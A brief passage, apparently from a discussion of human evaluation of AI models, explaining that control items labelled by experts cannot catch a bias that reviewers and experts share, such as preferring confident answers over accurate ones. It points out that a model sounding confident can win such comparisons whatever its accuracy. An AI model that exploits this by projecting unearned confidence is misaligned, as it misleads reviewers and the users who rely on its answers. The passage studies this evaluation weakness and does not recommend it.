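It would also miss any error that reviewers make consistently and share with the experts who labelled the control items. If both groups prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the model that sounds more confident will win, regardless of where its answers appear on the screen or when they are reviewed.
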